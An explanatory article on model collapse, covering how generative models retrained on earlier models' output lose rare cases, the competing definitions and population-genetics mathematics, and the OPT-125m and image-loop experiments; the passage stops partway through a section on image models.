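# Model collapse: what happens when AI models are trained on their own output

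## The retraining loop and what "collapse" means

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, and sometimes of overall quality, in generative AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. ChatGPT, for instance, runs on a large language model, which produces text. When people publish a model's output, later models can be trained on it and learn its errors. The term dates from a 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, who published the finished study in the journal *Nature* in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

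Researchers have since studied when a retraining loop loses rare cases, what prevents the loss, and whether the loss limits how far a model can improve by training on its own output or a weaker model's. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in which data they give each new model and what they count as collapse.

### What a generative model learns

A training set is a sample from a much larger body of possible data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, put the task formally. The examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ come from an unknown probability distribution $p_{data}$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its own distribution $p_\theta$ lies close to $p_{data}$. A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a share of the total probability, which is one. For a language model the outcomes are texts, cut into tokens (words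 or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

To generate text, the program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and draws again. Researchers call this sampling.

Much of the probability is concentrated in common patterns. The rest is spread thinly over many rare ones, called the tail, such as an obscure surname, a regional idiom, or a seldom-used function in a programming language. Each is improbable, but together they often make up a large share of the data. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalized groups, and they think a model must be able to represent such events to make fair predictions.

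The usual yardstick for a model is its test error, the average loss on fresh real data:

$$\text{test error}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x))]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the real data, $f$ the model and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty for each error. In language modelling the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is near zero when that probability was close to 1 and large when it was low. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

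An average can hide what happens to rare cases. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes test error from tail risk, which is the same average taken only over low-probability data. We can compare an early model with one several generations later, using an invented example in which 98% of tokens belong to common kinds of text and 2% to rare kinds.

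| | Share of tokens | Loss per token, early model | Loss per token, later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | 98% | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| Rare text | 2% | 5.00 | 9.90 |
| All text | 100% | 3.04 | 3.04 |

Overall perplexity is about 21 for both models, but on the rare text it rises from about 148 to about 20,000, and samples from the later model will hardly ever contain text of that kind. The overall figure stays the same only because the later model improves slightly on common text. Without that gain, the average loss would rise to 3.14, a perplexity of about 23, which is still a small increase given the near-total disappearance of the rare text.

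### Once round the loop

The loop begins with real data, which comes from people or the world. Developers train a first model on this data and sample from it to produce synthetic data. They then train a second model on a dataset that includes some or all of these samples, sample from that model, and repeat the process. Each round of training and sampling is called a generation. Xie and Hu write that, over successive generations, common patterns usually become over-represented, rare and complex ones thin out, and the outputs grow more alike.

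What the next model trains on can vary a good deal. Shumailov and colleagues write the distribution behind the next training set as a mixture,

$$p_{i+1}=\alpha_i\,p_{\theta_{i+1}}+\beta_i\,p_i+\gamma_i\,p_0,$$

with non-negative weights that add up to one. The weight $\alpha$ belongs to output from the newest model, $\beta$ to the data that the previous generation used, and $\gamma$ to the original real data. With $\alpha=1$ the loop is in the regime that later authors call *replace*: each model trains only on the output of the model before it. If every round produces 1,000 documents, the tenth model sees 1,000 documents from the ninth model and not one real document. Most of the early studies that raised the alarm worked this way.

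*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared *replace* with *accumulate*, in which each round adds its synthetic data to all the earlier data. The tenth model then trains on 10,000 documents, including the 1,000 real ones. The real share shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, but the number of real documents stays the same.

Under plain accumulate, the training set grows forever, and the cost of computing grows with it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, therefore added a middle case, *accumulate with a fixed-size subsample*. All data stay in the pool, but each model trains on a random draw of constant size. In the running example, the tenth model would see 1,000 of the 10,000 documents, about 100 of them real. This case represents a future in which developers cannot afford to train on everything on the web.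 In their experiments, test error climbed under replace, stayed bounded under accumulate, and was between the two with the subsample.

Replace makes comparisons clean because every model gets the same amount of data, but it assumes that developers discard the old data after each training run. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point instead to the training sets of Meta's Llama models, which grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably with human and machine text accumulating together. Accumulate is closer to this practice than Replace, but it is still a rough approximation. People keep producing new real data, which none of the three regimes includes, and developers filter what they collect. Kazdan and colleagues left out filtering and call their own experiments pessimistic for that reason. Models also usually train on output from outside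 their own lineage. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines models from different developers that unintentionally train on one another's text.

### Where the worry came from

The original concern was about the web. Language models learn largely from text that crawlers collect there, and until about 2023 people had written most of it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge and Edinburgh and a co-author of the preprint, explained the work that year on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. He asked what would happen to later versions of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, once models wrote most of the language online. He gave the example of a model that learns from Mozart and produces something a bit like Mozart without the sparkle, which he called Salieri. If the next model learns from Salieri, and so on, he asked, what will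 the fifth or sixth sound like?

Anderson expected text to turn to garbage within a few generations, and firms that had already scraped the web to gain an advantage over latecomers. He credited the writer Ted Chiang with an earlier version of the point. Chiang had compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the text on the internet, and copies of copies get worse. The group first called the effect "model dementia", but dropped the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected.

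Model-written text has since become a substantial part of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9 to 24.4%), and that the growth is accelerating. The estimate corrects for the detector's errors, but it counts whole pages, including some where a model only edited what a person had written. The share of synthetic text in a training set may be quite different, since it depends on what developers select.

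### Early and late collapse

In the *Nature* version, Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the next generation's training set, causing the next models to misrepresent reality. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much smaller variance, so its outputs are nearly all alike.

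The two-model example above is a case of early collapse, which a developer who watched only overall perplexity would miss. Late collapse is hard to overlook. The 2023 preprint described the late stage somewhat differently, saying that the model also entangles different modes, the separate peaks of the original distribution. A model of handwritten digits would do this if it blended threes and eights into a single in-between shape.

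Neither stage has a threshold for how much of the tail must be lost, or over how many generations, so other researchers set their own criteria.

### Eight definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many of the papers never explicitly defined the term, and some switched between definitions. The definitions fall into three groups, which describe collapse as rising test error, a deforming distribution, or additional data losing some of their value.

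Schaeffer and colleagues applied all eight definitions to one toy problem, linear regression, to show how much the choice matters. The loop fits a linear model to noisy data, generates new data from the fitted model plus fresh noise, and fits again. The last two columns of the table show whether this counts as collapse under each definition.

| Family | Collapse means that ... | Replace | Accumulate |
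|---|---|---|---|
| Rising test error | test error rises catastrophically | yes | no |
| Rising test error | test error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| Rising test error | test error grows without bound over the generations | yes | no |
| Deformed distribution | variance shrinks towards zero | no | no |
| Deformed distribution | modes of the real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
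| Deformed distribution | the tail of the real data disappears | no | no |
| Deformed distribution | models produce data with no counterpart in the real distribution | no | no |
| Falling value of extra data | the scaling law changes, so that test error no longer falls with more data as it does for real data | yes | yes |

The same mathematics therefore counts as collapse under four definitions when new data replaces the old, and under two when data accumulates. When data accumulates, the test error rises and then levels off, which meets the strict definition (any rise) but not the asymptotic one (growth without bound). The variance never vanishes in either case, because each round adds fresh noise of the same size.

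At least one published disagreement is about the definition of collapse. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied StyleGAN2, an image generator, in a loop that added synthetic faces to the real ones. The distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level, which they considered collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't dispute the measurements, but they reserve the word for error that grows without bound, so they read the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

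A single proof can also involve two definitions of collapse that measure different things. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, in a chain of fitted bell curves, the variance goes to zero while the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into its parts and find that it grows because the centre of the curve wanders away, not because the tails vanish.

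The survey warrants some caution because its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, also worked on both papers that introduced the accumulate regimes described above, and because it argues that the danger has been overstated. Schaeffer and colleagues assigned papers to definitions based on their own reading. Their list may also be incomplete, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention a "collapse to uniformity", a drift towards an even spread over all outcomes, which doesn't clearly fit any of the eight definitions.

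Model collapse is easily confused with mode collapse and catastrophic forgetting. In mode collapse, a generative model produces only one or a few of the kinds of output in its training data. This can happen in a single round of training on real data, whereas model collapse develops over a chain of models. Catastrophic forgetting, as Xie and Hu explain, occurs when a model learns a series of tasks and new training overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. This can happen without any synthetic data.

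The choice of definition matters most when the average and the tail behave differently. The case for accumulating data rests mainly on test error. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected other kinds of collapse, including the loss of the tail, to how data pass between generations. They expect test error to stay under control in practice, but they also expect future models to lose some of the real tail. They cannot tell how much or how quickly.

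## How repeated sampling removes rare cases

A finite sample leaves out some rare cases. If one person in a million has a certain surname, a random list of 100,000 people will contain that name only about one time in ten, so a model that learns surnames from the list alone will usually not learn it. Under Replace, each later model learns from a new finite list drawn from the previous model's output, and rare names can be lost in every round. This happens even if each model copies its training data perfectly.

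### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations. They regard statistical approximation error as the primary one. It comes from finite samples, shrinks as the sample grows, and would disappear with infinite data.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model's form cannot match the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two separate peaks. The fitted curve puts much of its probability in the gap between the peaks, however much data there is. Neural networks can approximate any distribution only as their size goes to infinity, so a real network may give some probability to impossible outputs and none to possible ones. Without the other two errors, this one would occur only once, because the second model would be fitting a single bell curve, which it could match exactly.

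Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly expressive model. Its causes include the choice of loss and the biases of stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that a learning error that persists from round to round keeps these models away from the real distribution, even if every round includes fresh real data.

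The errors also interact. A more expressive model may follow the true distribution more closely despite the noise in its sample, or it may reproduce the noise. If it overfits and gives high probability to a region that had no data, the next model trains on samples from that region as if they were real data.

### A fair lottery that ends with one winner

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see in a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly. Suppose a case has probability $q$ and the training set holds $M$ independent samples. Each sample misses the case with probability $1-q$, so all of them miss it with probability

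$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}.$$

We should expect $qM$ copies of the case. With one expected copy, the case is absent 37% of the time, and with five, less than 1%. An exact copier gives an absent case a probability of zero, so its output never contains the case and no later model in the chain can learn it.

If the loop runs long enough, only one case remains. Shumailov and colleagues prove this by treating the loop as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A dataset of $M$ identical samples can only reproduce itself, and every other dataset has some chance of eventually leading to such a dataset. They extend the argument to models on real computers, whose finite precision allows only finitely many parameter settings, provided the model can represent a distribution with a single outcome. The proof does not establish how long the loop takes to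 reach a single case.

Repeated sampling leaves a case's expected share unchanged, so a case that makes up 3% of one training set makes up 3% of the next on average. Eventually, its actual share must reach either zero or 100%, and the average can stay at 3% only if the case takes over 3% of the time and dies out the other 97%. More generally, a case that starts with probability $q$ eventually disappears with probability $1-q$. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove the same for the token that follows a given context in a simple language model.

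Population geneticists have long studied this process as the Wright–Fisher model. Each generation replaces the whole population by sampling with replacement from the one before, without selection or mutation, until only one genetic variant is left. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes how retraining corresponds to this model and argues that machine-learning researchers had largely overlooked the connection. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the process with Muller's ratchet, the one-way build-up of harmful mutations in populations that reproduce asexually. It concludes that a remedy has to act while copies of a rare case still survive somewhere.

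### Ten rounds with items that appear once

An exact copier trained on $M$ different items gives each a probability of $1/M$ and draws $M$ new samples. Each item gets one copy on average, but the actual number varies. For large $M$ it follows a Poisson distribution with mean one, so about 37% of the items get no copy and are lost in the first round, 37% get one and 26% get two or more.

The loss then slows, because some survivors have spare copies. Let $s(t)$ be the probability that an item with one copy is still present after $t$ rounds, with $s(0)=1$. In the first round the item leaves a Poisson number of copies with mean one. Each copy starts a line of its own, which lasts a further $t$ rounds with probability $s(t)$. The number of lines that last is then also Poisson, with mean $s(t)$, and the chance that there are none is $e^{-s(t)}$. This gives

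$$s(t+1)=1-e^{-s(t)}.$$

The surviving share is 63% after one round, 47% after two, 37% after three and about 16% after ten. Later it falls roughly as $2/t$, reaching about 2% after 100 rounds. The formula holds when the number of rounds is small compared with $M$.

The training set still contains $M$ samples, so the items that survive ten rounds have about six copies each on average. Resampling therefore concentrates the rare cases' combined share in fewer of them, without shrinking the expected total. A model first trained on 10,000 surnames that each appeared once would produce only about 1,600 of them after ten rounds, each about six times too often on average.

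An item with several copies disappears only if all its lines die out. With $c$ copies, its chance of surviving $t$ rounds is $1-(1-s(t))^c$.

| Copies in the first training set | Survives 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

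An item with 100 copies has about a one in 30 million chance of disappearing within ten rounds of sampling. An item with ten times as many copies lasts about ten times as many rounds.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give this rule a rigorous form. If an item appears $\lambda$ times in the original data, they show that

$$\Pr(\text{it survives } k \text{ rounds}) \ge 1-e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\le g_k\le\frac{3}{k},$$

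where $g_k$ comes from applying the function $1-e^{-x}$ over and over, as in the recursion above. The time to forget a word is therefore roughly proportional to its count in the original corpus. For an item with many copies, the chance of loss reaches one half after slightly fewer than three rounds per copy.

The researchers checked the result on n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. The models started from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and generated a million tokens per round. The bounds on the number of distinct tokens left closely matched the actual counts, even for models that used longer contexts than the proof covers.

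Suresh and colleagues emphasize that forgetting is slow, which is true for fairly frequent words and phrases. But by the same formula, about 37% of words that appear only once are lost in one round. A larger sample makes any given case less likely to be lost, because a case with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion tokens and about 1,000 times in a trillion. But the larger sample also includes rarer cases that appear only once, and these have the same 37% risk of being lost.

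### Where real networks differ

A neural network generalizes from its examples rather than storing their frequencies. It can give some probability to a sentence it never saw, so a missing case may return. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compares trained networks with Wright–Fisher drift and finds this in both of its sequence generators, one recurrent and one feedforward. They lose variety more slowly than drift predicts, but they also preserve spurious variants. Other departures from drift, such as sampling settings that favour likely tokens, can speed up the loss.

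Seddik and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of finite samples in a small GPT-2-style network. They trained it on Shakespeare's text, character by character, and then used this first model as the true distribution. All later models had the same architecture and training settings, so limited expressiveness should have had little effect. Under Replace, the predicted next-character probabilities still moved further and further from those of the early models. The shared settings don't remove errors from the learning procedure, so the experiment can't rule them out as a cause.

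### How long until one case is left

Seddik and colleagues call the end state, in which the model always produces the same token, total collapse. To find out how quickly a model approaches it, we can follow the probability $D_t$ that two random draws from the model differ. With probability $1/M$, the two draws are copies of the same training example and must be alike. Otherwise they copy two independent draws from the previous model. So

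$$D_t=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^t D_0.$$

With $M=1{,}000$, this measure of variety takes about 693 rounds to halve. From the same formula, Seddik and colleagues derive that the expected time to total collapse is between the order of $M$ and the order of $M^2$ rounds. Their simulations suggest that it is close to the order of $M$. In these simulations, training each model on the output of the last few models, instead of only the latest one, delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it.

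Schaeffer and colleagues propose a different rule, in which the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the sample size $M$ times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the outcomes. For $N$ equally likely outcomes it is $\ln N$, so under their rule the expected time is proportional to $M\ln N$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases.

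This can't be right for large $N$, as an argument from population genetics known as the coalescent makes clear. The argument follows the samples backwards. Every sample in the latest dataset is a copy of one in the dataset before, which is a copy of an earlier one, and so on. At each step back, any two lines of descent meet in the same parent with probability $1/M$. With $k$ separate lines there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the next merger takes about $2M/(k(k-1))$ rounds. Adding up the waits from $M$ lines down to one gives

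$$\sum_{k=2}^{M}\frac{2M}{k(k-1)}=2M\left(1-\frac1M\right)\approx 2M.$$

It takes about $2M$ rounds on average for every sample to descend from a single example in the first dataset, at which point all samples are identical. This average doesn't depend on the number of different outcomes at the start. If some of the first examples are already alike, the samples can become identical sooner, but not later.

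The entropy rule does hold for two outcomes. The usual large-sample approximation from population genetics gives an expected time of

$$-2M\sum_i(1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of outcome $i$. With two outcomes this equals $2M$ times the entropy, or about $1.39M$ rounds for an even split. With more outcomes the two formulas part. For 1,000 equally likely outcomes the time is just under $2M$, whereas $2M$ times the entropy would be $13.8M$. Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations from uniform distributions confirmed their rule, but such agreement can't continue as the number of outcomes grows.

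The correction hardly affects their main point about total collapse. They note that the world holds roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text. With a sample that size, $2M$ is two quadrillion generations, far more than could matter. But they also conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse, which doesn't follow if onset means losing the tail. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 items, all different at the start, under repeated resampling.

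| Rounds | Different items left, on average | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 632 | 99.8% |
| 10 | about 158 | 98.9% |
| 100 | about 20 | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | about 2.4 | 36.7% |
| 2,000 | about 1.4 | 13.5% |

After ten rounds, 84% of the items have disappeared, but two random draws are almost as likely to differ as they were at the start. Schaeffer and colleagues call total collapse only the most extreme outcome, and also simulate how entropy declines before it.

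The formula may also need the number of times each context occurs rather than the size of the whole corpus. A language model has to learn which token comes next in each context, and most long contexts are rare. If a phrase occurs ten times, the relevant $M$ for the word after it is ten, and the coalescent time is about 20 rounds. Seddik and colleagues therefore expect total collapse within a single context to come fairly quickly. Their model treats contexts as unrelated, but a real network applies what it learns from one phrase to similar ones. That should make the loss slower than the count for a single phrase implies, though these proofs don't establish how much slower.

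### When the data are continuous

Measurements such as height rarely repeat exactly, so counting copies is not useful for them. Their rare cases are values far from the average, which disappear as the model's distribution narrows. Researchers usually study this using a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In each round, they fit a curve to $M$ samples and draw $M$ new samples from it.

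Shumailov and colleagues' proof that the variance vanishes while the average distance from the original grows without limit assumes unbiased estimates of the mean and variance and a fixed sample size. The original data need not come from a bell curve, but their sample variance must not be zero. As the number of rounds $t$ grows,

$$\Sigma_t\to 0\ \text{ with probability } 1,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t),\mathcal{D}_0\right)\right]\to\infty.$$

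Here $\Sigma_t$ is the variance, or its equivalent for data with several dimensions, and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution. $W_2^2$ is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

To see why the variance vanishes, consider one round in one dimension. The new estimate of the variance is the old variance times a random factor,

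$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\sigma_t^2\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1},$$

where $\chi^2_{M-1}$ has the distribution of a sum of $M-1$ squared draws from a standard bell curve. The factor is one on average, so the expected variance stays constant for ever. Yet a typical run shrinks, because the factors multiply. Imagine a factor that is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. It too averages one, but a rise followed by a fall leaves $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of the original amount.

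Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to follow. The expected logarithm of the random factor is about $-1/(M-1)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln\sigma_t^2]\approx \ln\sigma_0^2-\frac{t}{M-1}.$$

With $M=100$, the typical variance halves in $99\times\ln 2$, or about 69, rounds. The probability of extreme values falls by much more than half. If the variance halves and the mean stays the same, the probability of a value at least three original standard deviations from the mean falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 45,000.

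Suresh and colleagues bound the chance that the standard deviation is still above some small value $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr(\sigma_t>\epsilon)\le\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\left(-\frac{t}{4M-1}\right).$$

For $M=100$, the bound gives 95% confidence that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 rounds. A typical run reaches that point in about 460 rounds. Both numbers grow in proportion to the sample size. Nearly the same bound holds for a symmetric pair of bell curves fitted by an approximate method.

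The average variance can stay constant while the variance of a typical run shrinks, because the variance of a few runs grows enormously. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) ran 10,000 chains of a version of the loop with a known mean, using 100 samples per round and an original variance of one. The share of chains with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% after 100 rounds to over 70% after 500. By then, the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error of the variance exceeded 12,000. A single chain with a variance of 10,000 adds about 10,000 to that average error, so one of the 10,000 chains accounted for most of it.

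Xu and colleagues therefore propose defining collapse by what a single chain of models will probably do. Developers train one chain, so they can learn little about it from an average over thousands of chains that is dominated by one extreme run. This definition is more useful for rare cases, since almost every chain eventually loses them.

### Why the average distance grows

For two bell curves in one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance has a simple form:

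$$W_2^2=(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2.$$

The mean term accounts for the unlimited growth. In each round, the estimated mean moves from its last position by a random step with variance $\sigma_t^2/M$. The steps have no preferred direction, so their expected squares add up. Since the expected variance remains at $\sigma_0^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2]=\frac{t\,\sigma_0^2}{M},$$

which increases in proportion to the number of rounds. Errors add up in a similar way in linear regression under Replace.

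In an individual run, the variance goes to zero, so the mean moves in ever smaller steps, and Suresh and colleagues show that it settles at a finite value. In a typical run, the variances of the steps add up to roughly $\sigma_0^2$, so the final mean is about one original standard deviation from where it started. The expected distance still goes to infinity because in rare runs the variance becomes huge before it shrinks.

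When Schaeffer and colleagues split the distance in this way, they give the limit of the spread term as zero, which appears to be a mistake. When $\sigma_t$ goes to zero, $(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2$ goes to $\sigma_0^2$, since all the original spread has gone. The expected value is larger still:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\sigma_t-\sigma_0)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]+\sigma_0^2-2\sigma_0\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t]\to 2\sigma_0^2.$$

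The limit follows because $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]$ stays at $\sigma_0^2$ while $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t]$ goes to zero. In several dimensions, the corresponding limits are the total original variance in a single run and twice that in expectation. The conclusion that the wandering mean causes the divergence still holds, because only the mean term can grow without bound. But the loss of spread leaves a permanent error, whereas a limit of zero would imply that it leaves none.

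### How fast samples must grow

All these results keep the sample size fixed. Xu and colleagues ask how quickly it would have to grow for a chain trained only on synthetic data to stay close to the truth. In their simplest example, the models estimate the mean of a bell curve whose variance is always one. The first model learns from $n$ real samples and round $t$ generates $c_t n$ synthetic ones. The expected squared error then approaches

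$$\frac1n\left(1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{c_t}\right).$$

The sum is finite if $c_t$ grows as $t^a$ with $a$ greater than one, so growth must be faster than linear. The 2023 preprint had already found this condition for a Gaussian example, and Xu and colleagues extend it to a broad class of models. With linear growth, the sum diverges slowly. If $c_t=t$, the error after 1,000 rounds is about 8.5 times that of the first model, compared with 1,000 times for a fixed sample size.

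A schedule that grows the sample fast enough to control random error can still fail if the learning procedure has a systematic error. In another example, each estimate is also shifted by $1/\sqrt{c_t n}$, always in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, but these shifts add up, so $\sum 1/\sqrt{c_t}$ must also be finite, which requires $a$ to be greater than two. By round 100, the sample would need to be more than 10,000 times its original size, compared with somewhat more than 100 times without these shifts.

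Larger samples protect rare items too. If the sample doubles every round, an item with one copy will have two on average in the next round, and the recursion becomes $s(t+1)=1-e^{-2s(t)}$. The survival probability settles at about 80%, so most single-copy items survive indefinitely and nearly all the losses occur in the first few rounds. However, the dataset is about 1,000 times as large after ten rounds. Even an infinite synthetic sample would preserve only what was in the first model. In the example of the mean, it would leave an error of $1/n$, the same as for the model trained on the real data.

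## Experiments in which synthetic data replace the real data

The proofs of tail loss assume that each model draws its output at random from its own distribution. In the best-known language experiment on model collapse, the models instead searched for probable text. Finite samples, the way a model generates text, and the training procedure can each cause a decline over successive generations, and most experiments combine all three.

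### The language experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller dataset called Wikitext-2. Its mean perplexity on this kind of text fell from 115 to 34.

To make synthetic data, the researchers cut the Wikitext-2 training text into blocks of 64 tokens, gave each block to the model as a prompt and had it write the next 64 tokens. The continuations formed a dataset the same size as the original. A model with no error would have reproduced Wikitext-2 exactly. The researchers then trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

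In one setting, each model trained for five epochs (complete passes through the data) and no real text stayed in the training set. Perplexity on real test text rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. When we convert perplexity to loss per token, fine-tuning on real text had cut the loss from 4.74 to 3.53, and the models trained on synthetic text reached 3.99 to 4.13, so they kept between a half and three-fifths of the improvement.

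In the other setting, the models trained for ten epochs, and each new training set included a random 10% of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation, and the perplexities they plot go no higher than the low forties. Because the two settings differ in both the number of epochs and the amount of real data, it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the real data.

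They also scored the generated text with the first model, which was trained on real data. Later generations produced more sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The output became more typical overall but developed a long tail of errors.

The most quoted illustration starts from a passage about the building of parish church towers. The first model's continuation, about Revival architecture, already contradicted itself by dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. Generation 1's output mentioned St Peter's Basilica in Rome or Buenos Aires, generation 5's listed two dozen languages, and generation 9's described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The example therefore shows a weak model getting worse, and a single prompt isn't enough to measure how often later models strayed this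 far.

Language models often repeat phrases, and Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition alone explained the decline. They applied a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the score of tokens already in the text. The models then chose less probable continuations, and models trained on this output did even worse, with perplexity double that of the original. Repeated phrases are therefore not the only cause. But a strong penalty also discourages the ordinary repetition of words such as articles and names, so the test introduced a new distortion into the text.

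### Beam search, real prompts and a small model

The models generated their text by five-way beam search, which builds a continuation token by token, keeps the five most probable partial versions at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. Suppose one word follows a phrase in 60% of cases and another in 40%, and the text after either word is equally predictable. Random sampling preserves this split on average, but beam search picks the first word every time, so the second disappears in a single round, however large the dataset.

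Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that even a perfect model would over-represent common text if its decoding method, the rule for choosing tokens, favoured probable sequences. Part of the shift that Shumailov and colleagues measured would therefore appear after one round, without recursion. Their experiment can't separate this part from the slower loss through finite samples that their proofs describe.

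Two other features of the design probably made the damage milder by letting in real information, even in the first setting, where the models trained only on synthetic text. Every generation used real Wikitext-2 passages as prompts, so each synthetic block continued something a person had written. Shumailov and colleagues also used real validation text to choose the best-performing model as the base for later generations, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

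The result is hard to apply to the web because the model was small and fine-tuned. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat the experiments with larger models and without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions from training. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a lot of real text, which should limit the damage. But Wikitext-2 is tiny compared with a web-scale training set, so rare cases appear in it fewer times and are more easily lost.

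*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) studied language models trained from scratch and described the question as pressing because most earlier work on such loops had dealt with images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and saw test error rise under Replace. Kazdan and colleagues report collapse under Replace in every kind of task they studied. The decline is therefore not limited to OPT-125m or to fine-tuning, although these experiments don't establish how fast a large model would decline.

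Schaeffer and colleagues object to the term "collapse" as well as to the design. Working from the 2023 preprint, they describe test perplexity as first rising, then falling and settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this doesn't show unlimited error, merged modes or a lost tail. They accept only one of their eight definitions of collapse as met, because later models began to produce text with no counterpart in the real data. Their percentages don't match the *Nature* version, where perplexity rises by 20 to 28 points from 34, an increase of 59% to 82%.

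They are right that the experiment does not show error growing without limit, but they go too far in treating the curve as evidence that the tail survived. Average perplexity can hide the loss of rare text, and Shumailov and colleagues did not report a separate score for it. The loss of rare text would explain the shift towards probable output, but beam search would produce some of that shift anyway.

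The experiment shows that training only on a predecessor's text made a small model clearly worse at predicting real text, even with real prompts in every round. The evidence for the late stage of collapse is much weaker. Shumailov and colleagues argue that the build-up of probable sequences will likely make models converge to a single output eventually, but they say that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few generations.

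### The image loops and the disputed plateau

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues compared three loops for training image models on generated images. The fully synthetic loop trains each new model only on synthetic images, as in Replace. The synthetic augmentation loop keeps the original real images and adds synthetic ones. The fresh data loop adds new real images each round. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh data loop avoided degradation in the 2023 experiments.

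For the fully synthetic loop, they gave a proof that includes a preference for typical outputs. As Shabgahi and colleagues present it, the expected variance shrinks by a constant factor in every round:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t\mid\Sigma_{t-1}]=\lambda\,\Sigma_{t-1},\qquad \lambda\le 1.$$

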